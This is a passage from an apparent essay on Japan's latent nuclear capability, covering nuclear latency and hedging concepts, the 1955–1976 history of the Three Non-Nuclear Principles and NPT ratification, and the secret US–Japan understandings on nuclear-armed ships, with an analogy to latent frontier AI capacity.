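# Japan's latent nuclear capability and what it suggests about restraint in frontier AI

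## What a latent nuclear capability is

A latent nuclear capability, or nuclear latency, is the materials, plants and skills that would let a state without nuclear weapons build them. Japan is the usual example. Since 1967 its governments have held to the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, a policy of not possessing nuclear weapons, producing them or allowing them into the country. Japan also owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, counts such material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly what a first weapon might need, and the agency sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Japan therefore owns about 5,500 significant quantities of plutonium.

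This breaks no treaty. The plutonium came from power-station fuel, Japan declares it to the inspectors, and the official plan is to burn it as fuel again. People who study the arrangement disagree about what it amounts to, partly because they use the same few words for different things.

### Two routes to the material

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, so a state has to make its own in specialised plants. Most analysts consider this the bottleneck in any weapons programme. It is also the part outsiders can most easily see and count.

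The first route is enrichment. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Most power reactors need only a few per cent, but the machines that make their fuel can, with more work, make uranium for a weapon. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, observe that enrichment beyond 20 per cent has few legitimate peaceful uses. Iran had reached 60 per cent before Israel and the United States bombed its plants in 2025.

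The second route uses a reactor. While the fuel is in use, some of its uranium turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel along with intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium and the leftover uranium from that waste. The plutonium is then called separated plutonium until a reactor irradiates it again. Its civil use is in MOX fuel, a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides that suitably licensed power reactors can burn. Any plutonium left in the used MOX fuel is again shielded by a barrier of radioactivity. A country that separates plutonium faster than its reactors burn it as MOX therefore builds up a stockpile, whatever its intentions.

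Poor economics might have closed this route long ago. In Johnson and Lewis's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a volume from the US National Defense University, the American analyst George Perkovich expected states to lose a convenient pretext for weapons work as nuclear power declined. He thought plutonium fuel was proving especially uncompetitive. Three decades later, Levite and Dalton describe a massive expansion of nuclear energy and more access to fissile material.

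*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) defines latency by hardware alone, as an operating enrichment or reprocessing capability. It counts ten states that had this capability and went on to obtain weapons, and 32 others that have had it at some time. By that definition, latency is fairly common and usually does not lead to weapons. Japan stands out for how much capability it has accumulated and how long it has remained latent.

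### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves open

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member agrees not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspection of its nuclear material. The treaty does not define "manufacture", and it does not prohibit members from enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel or stockpiling the material produced. A member can withdraw on three months' notice if it judges its supreme interests to be at stake.

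Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators understood this gap and left it deliberately, because many governments would renounce the bomb only if they kept some way to build one in an emergency. The bargain seemed tolerable because everyone assumed that fissile material was hard to make and harder to hide, and that states without weapons would mostly not stockpile weapons-grade material on a pretext. Centrifuges have since become cheaper and easier to hide, which has weakened the first two assumptions.

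Under safeguards, the IAEA's term for its inspections and accounting, inspectors check that a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is where the state reported it, and look for signs that the declaration is incomplete. Their routine mandate covers only nuclear material and related activities. It excludes warhead engineering, missiles and military planning unless the UN Security Council grants wider powers in a particular case. The agency can therefore vouch for Japan's plutonium accounts but not for what a future Japanese cabinet might decide.

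North Korea was an early example of the problem. In a 1994 volume edited by Johnson and Lewis, Leonard Spector considered what would happen if North Korea reprocessed its spent fuel under inspection. It would breach an understanding with Washington but would not violate IAEA rules or the NPT. Within several months it would have enough plutonium for four or five weapons, and it could then expel the inspectors and build a small arsenal within weeks. Spector expected the North Koreans to defend themselves by citing Japan, which was extracting plutonium under inspection without American objection. They would have been right on the legal point. The two cases differed in the governments' records and in how far other states trusted them, which the treaty does not address.

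### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Hedging means deliberately keeping a latent capability as insurance. A threshold state is one judged able to build a nuclear weapon soon after deciding to, which Levite and Dalton define as building at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months. They reserve "latency" for capability that a state accumulates through peaceful or other military programmes without intending to create a weapons option.

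That last restriction is a problem because it makes the definition depend on a motive that nobody can inspect. It is clearer to use "latency" for the capability, as Whitlark and Mehta do, and "hedging" for the purpose behind it. Nobody seriously disputes that Japan has a latent capability, which is a matter of plants and people. Claiming that Japan is hedging requires separate evidence about its intentions.

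Breakout time is the time from the decision to build a forbidden or renounced capability to having it. In nuclear matters analysts often shrink this to the time a state would need to produce one significant quantity of material, since that is the part they can calculate. Applied to Japan, the shortcut gives an answer of nearly zero, which is plainly not how long a Japanese bomb would take. Levite and Dalton list four other things that a credible threshold posture needs:

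- the ability to turn the material into a working device;
- a vehicle to deliver it;
- forces able to deploy, protect and command it;
- a policy for holding the option and for exercising it.

A state that already has a lot of plutonium would spend almost all of its breakout time on the items in that list, which safeguards do not routinely cover.

Levite and Dalton mention in passing that Japan could likely develop nuclear weapons "within a matter of months", but add that there is little public evidence of active plans. Japan may therefore be a threshold state if time is the only criterion. Their fuller test also requires an intention to reach the threshold, a plan to convert the capability quickly and a concept for using it politically, and the public evidence is not enough to show that Japan meets it.

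Short estimates of how long a state would need to build a weapon warrant caution. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, shows that journalists, diplomats and scholars have misread IAEA reports and so exaggerated how many states could build a weapon quickly. He also faults the technical literature for neglecting the political factors that determine whether a government can carry out such a project. Insiders can also be wrong. Levite and Dalton recall that Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible.

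### Deterrence without finished weapons

If a country has a latent capability and other governments know about it, it might deter them even though no weapon exists. A recessed deterrent is one that rests on this known ability to produce weapons rather than on weapons ready for use. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* finds the idea as early as 1946, in a proposal under which each country's ability to build weapons would discourage the others from building theirs.

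Jonathan Schell, an American writer, gave the idea its best-known form. His book *The Fate of the Earth* had described what a nuclear war would do, and critics complained that it offered no way to abolish nuclear weapons. He replied with *The Abolition* (1984), as the historian Martin Sherwin recounts in an interview with the Library of America. Schell accepted that nobody can uninvent nuclear knowledge, the standard objection to disarmament, but argued that this knowledge would sustain abolition. If every state knows how to rebuild its weapons, a state considering cheating knows it would gain only a short lead before its rivals rearm. Schell called this "weaponless deterrence".

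McFarlane (1984), reviewing *The Abolition* for a Canadian peace paper, objected that its plan relied on continuing the policy of deterrence, and a critic in The New York Review of Books complained that the plan left the world living under nuclear deterrence much as before. Both were right about that, although living under a threat that takes weeks to carry out is different from living under one that takes minutes.

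Perkovich reached a similar conclusion by starting with two actual rivals. His 1993 article in *Foreign Policy*, summarised in Down To Earth's *Safe deterrent* (1993), reported the CIA's belief that neither India nor Pakistan kept assembled or deployed bombs, and proposed that they formalise this in a verifiable agreement. He called the result "nonweaponized deterrence". His 1995 chapter for Johnson and Lewis explains how it would work. Both states would declare that they would not assemble or deploy weapons. Inspectors would concentrate on missiles and modified aircraft, which are large and visible, because a finished weapon core is so small that neither side could be sure the other had given its cores up. The two governments would then agree how much preparation to allow. The aim was to put time between a crisis and a decision, between a decision and an assembled bomb, and between the bomb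 and its use.

One objection is that the arrangement is permanently unstable, because a race to assemble weapons could start at any moment. Perkovich answered that two countries hostile enough to cheat would never have reached the agreement. This is not very reassuring, since relations can worsen after the signing. India and Pakistan both went on to test nuclear weapons in 1998.

*Recessed Deterrence in South Asia* (2023) credits the Indian phrase "recessed deterrence" to the strategist Jasjit Singh and notes that Ashley Tellis developed it in 2001. In this usage, the weapons largely exist. *India's Recessed Deterrence*, an article in *The Washington Quarterly*, describes a peacetime posture in which warheads are kept semi-assembled or in pieces, apart from their missiles and aircraft. Michael Mazarr's *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) extended the idea to the established nuclear powers,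 considering the possibility that they might give up assembled weapons and rely on being able to reconstitute them.

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a later theoretical work, describes three ways a state might deter an adversary with a latent capability: it can threaten to arm if provoked (proliferation), threaten to build weapons during a war and strike late (delayed attack), or benefit from the adversary's suspicion that it already has a hidden weapon (doubt). The work takes a position between scholars who dismiss latent deterrence and those who consider latency an effective substitute for a finished arsenal. Iran's experience favours the sceptics. It had accumulated several significant quantities of near-weapons-grade uranium, yet Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026. Levite and Dalton think Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping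 short of the bomb had left them exposed. Iran's capability may even have prompted the attacks. But Iran was an adversary of the states that struck it, so its case does not settle how latency works for an American ally.

Japan fits the term "recessed deterrent" less well than the people who apply it tend to admit. India and Pakistan were outside the NPT, had weapon components or were close to having them, and faced stronger neighbours without a great power's guarantee. Perkovich defended their position as a response to these special circumstances and held that it gave NPT members no excuse to follow. Japan is an NPT member with no known weapon components. It is also covered by extended deterrence, or the nuclear umbrella, which is the American promise to defend it with all US forces, including nuclear ones. (It does not take part in nuclear sharing, under which some NATO allies host American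 nuclear weapons and help to plan their use or deliver them.) Johnson and Lewis, introducing their volume, write that such guarantees played a critical role in discouraging Germany and Japan from building their own arsenals. If the American guarantee is what deters Japan's adversaries, Japan's plutonium may have no deterrent effect. The claim that Japan has a recessed deterrent is therefore a hypothesis, and supporting it requires evidence that Tokyo intends the plutonium to deter or that some other government is deterred by it.

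### The same position in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. These models can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks across many fields. Developers train them by running enormous calculations over text and other data, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable computers can run or modify such an open-weight model without having trained it. Open-weight models have no close nuclear counterpart, which complicates the comparison. A state has latent frontier AI capacity if it trains no frontier models but has the chips, power, data, people and money to start. These resources correspond to the plants and plutonium in the nuclear case. The question is whether Japan would accept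 in AI the position it has long held in nuclear arms, forgoing frontier development while keeping the means to begin it.

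## How Japan renounced the bomb and kept the option, 1955–1976

Japan developed its nuclear position in steps over about twenty years. The first was the Atomic Energy Basic Act, which the Diet (Japan's parliament) passed in December 1955, as the country was starting on nuclear power. The Act limits atomic energy to peaceful purposes. The government reads Article 2 as a ban on possessing or making nuclear weapons, according to *我が国の取組み* ("Japan's Efforts"), a reference text from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the state nuclear research body.

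The governments of the 1950s kept the question open. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi told the Diet that the constitution, whose Article 9 renounces war, did not forbid nuclear weapons held purely for self-defence, but he did not use the right he claimed. The Nautilus Institute (2013), introducing an American report of August 1957, describes him as stuck between a belief that Japan's defence required such weapons and a public largely opposed to making them. A 1959 Foreign Ministry paper warned that declaring Japan would not go nuclear could reduce its flexibility on security, as The Japan Times reported in *No nuke policy ruled out years before declaration* (2008).

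### China's test and the American assurance

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, during the Tokyo Olympics. Prime Minister Hayato Ikeda thought it mattered little militarily and worried more about its political and psychological effect in Asia. Illness forced him to resign within weeks, and Eisaku Satō, Kishi's younger brother, succeeded him.

The Cabinet Research Office, an intelligence agency directly under the cabinet, was by then commissioning studies of nuclear policy. The researcher Toshimitsu Kishi traced seventeen of them, from 1963 to 1970, in *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration* (2018). Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, wrote the study dated 2 December 1964, which followed the Chinese test.

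Wakaizumi accepted the logic of a Japanese bomb. Once China had hydrogen bombs and the rockets to carry them, the American promise to defend Japan might look less reliable. But to face China and the Soviet Union alone, Japan would need a massive arsenal able to survive attack, which it could not afford. Public opinion, the constitution, the Basic Act and Washington also stood in the way. He therefore advised relying on the United States and getting firmer confirmation of its nuclear guarantee, while keeping a latent ability to arm in case arming became unavoidable. He said Japan should stay ahead of China in science and industry, and demonstrate its lead through civil nuclear power and satellites launched on Japanese rockets. This was a hedging strategy, but Wakaizumi was an outside academic and his report was not binding.

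In January 1965 Satō went to Washington and asked whether the United States would protect Japan under its nuclear umbrella. President Lyndon Johnson replied, "You have my assurance." Satō also told Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, that Japan had the technical ability to make nuclear weapons but no interest in them, and would not follow Charles de Gaulle's France, as The Japan Times recounts in *Stick to nonnuclear policy* (2008). But if war broke out with China, he expected the United States to "retaliate immediately using nuclear weapons", according to the declassified Japanese record reported by Dawn. He suggested that American ships could go into action at once. Namba (2009), in *Motives behind release of documents on "nuclear retaliation"*, notes that this suggestion could mean he was willing to let nuclear weapons into Japan.

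Toshimitsu Kishi finds it hard to believe that Wakaizumi's report did not influence the prime minister. Copies went to the Prime Minister's Office, but Kishi is inferring that he read the report and was influenced by it.

The United States also sold Japan reactors as a way to keep it from building nuclear weapons. *The Chinese Nuclear Test and 'Atoms for Peace'* (Yamazaki, 2014) treats the light-water reactors supplied to Japan under a 1968 agreement as partly a measure against Japanese nuclear armament. These reactors run on enriched uranium, which Japan depended on the United States to supply. *Nuclear energy and nuclear-weapon potential* (Kurosaki, 2017) argues that this dependence made it politically harder for Japan to build a bomb, even though the civil programme as a whole was giving it the potential to do so.

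### The three principles and the umbrella

On 8 March 1967 two advisers, the political scientist Teiji Yabe and the former National Defense College president Kiichi Saeki, briefed Satō on nuclear policy. The report they probably gave him advised against a Japanese arsenal because arming would signal distrust of the Americans and undermine the security treaty. It recommended extending the treaty, seeking to join discussions of how the United States deployed its nuclear forces, and preparing for a possible need to bring American nuclear weapons into Japan.

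Only the first seven pages of the report survive. A month later, the US State Department's intelligence arm, the Bureau of Intelligence and Research, described a Japanese position paper alongside articles by Saeki. The position paper also advised reserving the right to produce nuclear weapons in the future. If it was the same report, that advice was probably in the missing pages. According to an American document published by the National Security Archive, Satō reportedly responded to the position paper by asking how long Japan would need to produce a bomb after deciding to.

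In December 1967, the United States was about to return the Ogasawara islands, which it had held since the war, and the Diet wanted to know whether they would come back free of nuclear weapons. On 11 December, Satō told the lower house's Budget Committee that Japan had three principles: "not possessing, not producing and not permitting the introduction of nuclear weapons", in the official English of the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Three Non-Nuclear Principles*. In that version, he undertakes to keep Japan safe under the principles. In the Japanese text, which JAEA reprints, he is more open, asking how Japan's safety could be secured under the constitution and the principles, and saying that finding the answer was his responsibility.

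On 30 January 1968, Prime Minister Satō presented nuclear policy to the Diet as four pillars: the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, the promotion of nuclear disarmament, reliance on American nuclear deterrence, and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Someone in the chamber shouted that he was lying, and Satō stopped to deny it, according to minutes quoted in *Global Nuclear Disarmament and Northeast Asia Security* (Umebayashi, 2004). Pairing the principles with American deterrence made them much easier to defend, because Japan could promise to do without its own nuclear weapons and still have nuclear protection. It also made the promise look conditional, since losing American protection would have removed one of the four pillars.

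Satō's own commitment to the principles is uncertain. In September 1968 his chief secretary, Minoru Kusuda, noted in his diary that the prime minister had talked of resigning after declaring that Japan should arm itself with nuclear weapons. Kusuda told him it was too early. Kurosaki takes the entry as evidence that Satō still favoured eventual armament and knew that saying so could end his career. One private conversation is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that the principles expressed a settled conviction.

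### The study that advised against a bomb

The Cabinet Research Office now commissioned a full feasibility study. Yuri Kase's 2001 article in The Nonproliferation Review introduced the study to English-language readers. Its core group had four members: Hidetake Kakihana, a nuclear chemist and later a deputy director general of the IAEA; Yonosuke Nagai, a political scientist; Hisashi Maeda, a journalist who specialised in disarmament; and Michio Royama, a scholar of international politics. They first met on the day Satō presented his four pillars and held about sixteen meetings over the next thirteen months. Kakihana was the main author of the technical volume, finished in September 1968, and Royama of the strategic volume, finished in January 1970.

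The technical volume, as Toshimitsu Kishi summarises it, begins with the fissile material Japan could obtain. Japan could not enrich uranium, so a bomb would have to use plutonium. The reactors at Tokai could produce about 100 kilograms of it a year in their spent fuel, or twelve significant quantities by today's IAEA accounting. But the reactors were under IAEA safeguards, and Japan had no plant yet to separate the plutonium, though it planned to build one by 1972.

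A plutonium bomb works by implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the core from all sides at once. The group thought that developing one would require at least four test explosions and, judging by the pace of the existing nuclear powers, estimated that it would take six years. Missiles would probably take longer. Japan could make solid rocket fuel like that in the American Polaris missile, but it had few guidance engineers and little basic knowledge of guidance, so a guidance system would take at least eight years.

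The group estimated the cost of two nuclear forces. A "modest" force, a term from UN secretary-general U Thant's classification, would cost an average of 61.2 billion yen a year for ten years (about $170 million at the exchange rate of the time). A small but high-performance force would cost 201.6 billion yen a year (about $560 million). The group expected the expense to strain the budget and doubted that the government could persuade the engineers it needed to do the work. It left open whether Japan should build nuclear weapons, but concluded that making a few plutonium bombs would be possible and relatively easy, while building a force of any military value would face a great many obstacles.

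Royama's volume closed the question. He expected China to be able to strike the United States during the 1970s and Japan sooner, and he took seriously the worry that Washington might then hesitate to defend Tokyo. France had built its own arsenal for much the same reason. But he thought the comparison failed, for several reasons:

- About half of Japan's population and major industry lay in one urban belt along the Pacific coast, so Japan could not tolerate even a single hydrogen bomb.
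- France faced one nuclear adversary, the Soviet Union, while Japan faced China as well.
- Stable deterrence requires enemies to be able to talk in a crisis, and Japan had no diplomatic relations with China.
- French weapons did not threaten France's allies, whereas Japanese ones would alarm China and make both superpowers suspicious.

He concluded that nuclear weapons would not make Japan safer and that their prestige would fade quickly. The hardest argument to rebut is the one about Japan's geography, which no amount of money or engineering would change.

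The inquiry was not neutral. Its foreword already assumed that Japan would join the NPT and remain non-nuclear, and Kakihana later recalled that he and most of the others involved opposed a Japanese bomb. Kurosaki compared the technical volume with a 1965 US government assessment and found that the Japanese volume did not examine every feasible route to a weapon. Its six-year estimate may therefore have been too long even then.

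The study was not binding either. The office printed 200 copies and sent them to Satō and others through Kusuda. Satō had announced the principles before the group first met, so the study could not have caused that policy, though it could supply reasons for it. Minro Shigaki, the official in charge of the study, remembered hearing that his director had told Satō a bomb was technically possible and that Satō had answered that "going nuclear is much harder than you believe", but no document confirms the exchange.

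When the Asahi Shimbun newspaper revealed the study in 1994, it became known as secret research into a Japanese bomb. Toshimitsu Kishi considers this very misleading. The report has no secrecy stamp, and Royama's volume, which made the case against a bomb, appeared in 1970 in both the office's own monthly and a book he wrote. Kishi thinks the office wanted to win the public over to a non-nuclear policy. That is persuasive for Royama's volume, but the evidence of publication does not extend to Kakihana's. The office seems to have kept to itself that volume's estimate of what building a bomb would take, including its finding that a few would be relatively easy.

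### The Foreign Ministry paper of 1969

Foreign Ministry officials were meanwhile discussing how to keep the option. The *Outline of Japan's Foreign Policy*, dated 25 September 1969, came from the Foreign Policy Planning Committee, where senior officials debated major questions freely. It took the orthodox view that Japan could not build its own nuclear deterrent against China and the Soviet Union, whatever the constitution allowed, and that Japan's security depended heavily on the American deterrent. It recommended a policy of not possessing nuclear weapons "for the time being", whether or not Japan joined the NPT. But it also said that Japan should always keep the economic and technical potential to make them, and make sure that nobody restricted that potential.

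The Mainichi Shimbun disclosed the paper in 1994. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Decision To Ensure Nuclear-Arms Potential Revealed* repeated its account of a secret decision and a policy guideline. The paper's preface does not support this account. According to the preface, the paper was meant to settle the committee's own views and help its later planning, not to serve as a guideline for the whole ministry. The paper therefore formally bound no one, including the officials who wrote it. The preface is quoted in the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *「“核”を求めた日本」報道において取り上げられた文書等に関する外務省調査報告書* (2010), a report on an inquiry prompted by a television documentary.

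The political leadership did know about it. Foreign Minister Kiichi Aichi attended two of the four meetings on the draft, and he used Japan's nuclear capability in diplomacy before the committee had finished advising the ministry to keep it. In Moscow on 4 September 1969, between the second meeting and the final text, the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, pressed Japan to join the NPT. Aichi replied that Japan could arm itself with nuclear weapons but that its people were firmly resolved not to, as The Japan Times reported in *Japan opted out of nukes in 69* (2007).

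That February the ministry's planners had gone further in talks with West German counterparts at the resort of Hakone. Egon Bahr, who led the German side, wrote a secret memorandum nine days after the talks began. It said the Japanese expected that within ten to fifteen years of signing the NPT some extraordinary event might free Japan from it, such as an Indian bomb or an American nuclear deal with China. It also said some younger officials had suggested that even careful inspection could not stop a country diverting about 5 per cent of its fissile material. The Japanese minutes contain none of this, and the three surviving officials whom the Foreign Ministry interviewed in 2010 did not remember it, though the ministry conceded that it could not rule out such remarks. Bahr had no obvious reason to invent them, and he wrote soon after the talks. But the meetings were for brainstorming, and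 no record shows that any politician had authorised what the planners told him.

Probably no one carried out the 1969 advice as a programme. Kurosaki argues that the latent capability was real but that nobody had developed it deliberately, because the ministries, utilities and politicians involved in nuclear power did not coordinate well enough. On that view, the committee was recommending that Japan keep a capability it was going to get from its civil nuclear industry anyway.

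### Joining the treaty, 1970–1976

Japan became a full party to the NPT nearly eight years after the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The Foreign Ministry set out Japan's early demands in *Our Lobbying on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Draft)* (1966). Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime* singles out two that the government considered indispensable: the right to let American nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency, and the right to consult Washington about nuclear weapons. The ministry was working to protect the first of these rights a year before Satō promised not to allow nuclear weapons into Japan.

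Status also mattered. In planning talks with the Americans in November 1966, one participant said Japan could not bear to be ranked permanently as a second-class country. Takezo Shimoda, the ambassador in Washington, cabled in July 1969 that Japan should stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thought it could trade its signature for concessions elsewhere, including on the return of Okinawa, and that Japan and West Germany might together use their potential to build nuclear weapons as leverage to make the nuclear powers disarm.

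The arguments for joining were more mundane. One official pointed out in 1968 that civil nuclear power would be impossible if Japan stayed outside the treaty and the United States cut off its supply of enriched uranium. A briefing for the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) in August 1969 listed the loss of a "free hand" to arm as the treaty's first disadvantage, but added that this had no practical effect as long as Japan kept to its existing policy. Few members of the public wanted the free hand in any case. In a government survey of 1967, 10 per cent of respondents thought Japan should consider nuclear weapons of its own in future, while 19 per cent preferred neutrality.

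Japan signed the NPT on 3 February 1970, a month before it took effect. Countries that joined later would have to sign and ratify at the same time, and the LDP had agreed to signing only if a careful review preceded ratification. The government's signing statement set out what it wanted in the meantime, including real steps towards disarmament and better security guarantees for states without nuclear weapons. It also "noted" the right to withdraw under Article 10. A ministry paper written nine days later to answer critics said more bluntly that the survival of the US–Japan security treaty was a premise of Japan's membership, and that Japan could naturally leave the NPT if the loss of that treaty endangered it.

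In the statement, Japan made more detailed demands on behalf of civil industry. It wanted a safeguards agreement no less favourable than any other member's. Inspections were to be simple and inexpensive, concentrate on key points of the fuel cycle, use Japan's own accounting system and protect industrial secrets. Japan also insisted that nobody should prohibit or restrict a civil activity merely because it could also serve to make weapons. This demand mattered most for the latent capability because it covered enrichment and reprocessing.

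In practice, equal treatment meant parity with Euratom, the European nuclear community, which had its own inspectors and was negotiating terms with the IAEA. Those negotiations lasted until 1973, and Kurosaki considers their length a major cause of Japan's delay. In February 1975 Japan and the IAEA agreed on simplified inspections that would use the Japanese accounting system as fully as possible, which gave the industry most of what it wanted.

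Okinawa's coming return from American rule had meanwhile led parliament to back the principles formally for the first time. On 24 November 1971, six months before the handover, the lower house resolved that the government should observe the Three Non-Nuclear Principles and make clear that Okinawa would have no nuclear weapons at the handover and that none would enter later. Satō had already signed a secret minute with President Richard Nixon in 1969 that allowed for nuclear weapons to be brought back to the island in an emergency.

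When Prime Minister Takeo Miki set out to ratify the NPT in January 1975, the resistance came largely from the right of his own party. Takeda shows that much of it had little to do with the treaty. Some LDP members wanted to drop the ban on introducing nuclear weapons into Japan and keep only the other two non-nuclear principles, while others wanted to apply the ban only to weapons on land. They needed reassurance from Washington, and Miki got it. In August 1975 he and President Gerald Ford announced that the United States would defend Japan against armed attack, nuclear or conventional. The Japanese Foreign Ministry treats this as the first public statement of the American nuclear umbrella, ten years after Johnson had given his assurance in private.

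The ministry argued internally that a Japanese bomb was unrealistic, so Japan would give up little by joining the treaty, and that early ratification would secure the supply of American enriched uranium. The lower house approved the treaty in April 1976 and the upper house in May, while most politicians were preoccupied with the Lockheed bribery scandal. Japan ratified it on 8 June.

### What binds Japan in law

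The renunciation rests on several instruments of different legal rank:

| Instrument | What it covers | How a government could get out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Basic Act, 1955 | Possession and production, on the government's reading of Article 2 | Have the Diet amend the Act |
| Exchange of notes with the United States, 1960 | Major changes in the equipment of US forces in Japan, which the government says include nuclear weapons | Say yes when Washington consults it |
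| NPT, ratified 1976 | Manufacture and acquisition | Withdraw on three months' notice, citing supreme interests |
| Diet resolutions, from 1971 | All three principles | No legal step needed; the cost is political |

The principles are thus a government policy that the Diet has endorsed, not a statute. Opponents proposed several times to make them law, but ministers answered that this was unnecessary because the policy was well known at home and abroad and any government would respect the Diet's resolutions. When committees in both houses approved the NPT, they called the principles established national policy. According to Japan Press Weekly's *Three Non-nuclear Principles have been confirmed by successive governments as 'national policy'*, Miki said in 1975 that future cabinets must not alter them, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda compared them to the constitution in 1978. That comparison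 exaggerates their legal standing, because amending the constitution takes two-thirds of each house and a referendum, whereas a cabinet could change the principles by announcing a new policy.

The ban on introduction has the weakest legal basis. The Basic Act and the NPT separately prohibit a Japanese bomb, but no Japanese statute bars American weapons from the country. The government has only promised to refuse them if asked. The prohibitions on possession and production are not permanent either. The scholar Llewelyn Hughes, whom Samuels and Schoff quote, calls the formal barriers to a Japanese bomb "surmountable", although he rejects the idea that Japan is hedging.

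## The secret understandings on nuclear-armed ships, 1960–2010

Japan's promise to refuse American nuclear weapons applied only if the United States asked to bring them in, and it did not ask about its ships. For about thirty years, US warships probably carried nuclear weapons into Japanese ports, while ministers assured the Diet that since the Americans had not raised the matter, none could be aboard.

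### The clause and the confidential record

The security treaty of 1951 let the United States station forces in Japan and gave Japan no say in their use. Kishi wanted a say when he renegotiated the treaty, above all over nuclear weapons. In an exchange of notes attached to the new treaty of January 1960, the United States agreed to consult Japan before making major changes in the deployment of its forces into Japan or in their equipment, and before using Japanese bases for combat elsewhere. The notes do not mention nuclear weapons, ships or port calls.

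Foreign Minister Aiichirō Fujiyama and the American ambassador, Douglas MacArthur II (the general's nephew), initialled a confidential Record of Discussion containing the definitions on 6 January 1960. Clause 2A defines a major change in equipment as "the introduction into Japan of nuclear weapons", including longer-range missiles, and the building of bases for them. Under clause 2C, prior consultation would not affect "present procedures" for American warships entering Japanese waters and ports. Those procedures required a ship to give notice of its arrival, but not to disclose whether it carried nuclear weapons.

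Washington read the two clauses together to mean that "introducing" a weapon meant placing or installing it on Japanese soil, so nuclear-armed ships could come and go as before. Tokyo told the public the opposite. During the ratification debate, the head of the Defence Agency, Munenori Akagi, said that the US Seventh Fleet would need prior consultation to enter port with nuclear arms.

Whether the Japanese negotiators knowingly accepted the American reading is still disputed. Documents collected by a panel of six professors, who examined the question for the Japanese Foreign Ministry in 2009–10, show that both sides avoided the subject of nuclear-armed ships. In September 1958 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, asked Ambassador MacArthur what would happen to such ships. MacArthur replied that the Japanese government would never raise the matter, and that if the Americans asked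 now, the answer would clearly be no. The State Department then instructed him to establish that the ships would continue to enter as in the past. When the talks opened on 4 October, he told the Japanese only that the existing procedures for warships would continue, and did not mention that some of the warships might be nuclear-armed.

The Japanese side had reason to notice this. That summer, Foreign Ministry officials had drafted a letter requiring Japan's consent for nuclear weapons even on ships and aircraft that entered temporarily, though they seem never to have shown it to the Americans. Fujiyama recalled in 1981 that MacArthur had told him the whereabouts of nuclear weapons were too secret for the two governments to consult about particular ships. He said the negotiators had left the point unclear.

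The secrecy MacArthur described had been formal policy since January 1958, when American officials adopted a rule of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons in any foreign country. Consulting Tokyo only about armed ships would have broken this rule by revealing which ships were armed. The panel reasoned that applying both the rule and the consultation requirement would have kept the whole Seventh Fleet out of Japanese ports, and without the fleet the alliance could hardly have worked. New Zealand later turned away ships whose armament Washington would not disclose, and its alliance with the United States was suspended.

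### What Reischauer told Ōhira

In March 1963 Prime Minister Ikeda told the Diet that Japan would not let ships carrying nuclear warheads call at its ports. President John F. Kennedy hurriedly called a meeting, where he and his officials discussed whether Ikeda knew of the 1960 understanding, according to an American file described in *Denial of nuclear armed ships puzzled Kennedy* (The Japan Times, 2000). On 3 April Ambassador Edwin Reischauer invited Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ōhira to breakfast and explained that "introduction" did not cover weapons aboard a visiting ship.

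Accounts of Ōhira's reply differ. Reischauer cabled that the two men had reached full mutual understanding. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Ohira approved entry of nuclear-armed vessels in 1963* reports that, according to the same telegram, Ōhira promised his government would use the Japanese verb *mochikomu* ("bring in") as Washington used "introduce". But Fumihiko Tōgō, who had handled much of the 1960 negotiation, later wrote that Ōhira had expressed no view, and the embassy's interpreter remembered him answering only "haai", a drawn-out yes. Ten days after the breakfast, the Japanese Foreign Ministry recorded in a secret note that the two governments had no separate agreement on what "introduction" meant. Thomas Shoesmith, a senior American diplomat, said in 1977 that Washington had once believed Ōhira accepted its position but no longer did.

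The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Strategy Project* lists the cable under a heading stating that Ōhira agreed to lie. The evidence shows only that Ōhira, then foreign minister, knew from April 1963 how the Americans interpreted the record and did not object.

Washington worried that Ōhira's successors would not know what he and Reischauer had discussed. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documents show U.S. pressed Japan in 1964 not to reverse* reports that in September 1964 the State Department wanted Reischauer to find out how widely Ōhira had shared it. That December the ambassador apparently briefed Satō, who did not object either. If so, Satō knew how Washington would interpret the third non-nuclear principle three years before he announced it.

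In a January 1968 memorandum, Tōgō, by then a senior official, wrote that politics and military needs prevented either side from changing its position, so Japan should continue as it was until the situation abroad or public attitudes at home changed greatly. Officials used the memorandum to brief prime ministers and foreign ministers for the next two decades. The same week Tōgō wrote it, after the American aircraft carrier *Enterprise* had called at Sasebo, Satō told the Diet he was convinced the ship carried no nuclear weapons, because the Americans knew Japan's position and would respect the treaty.

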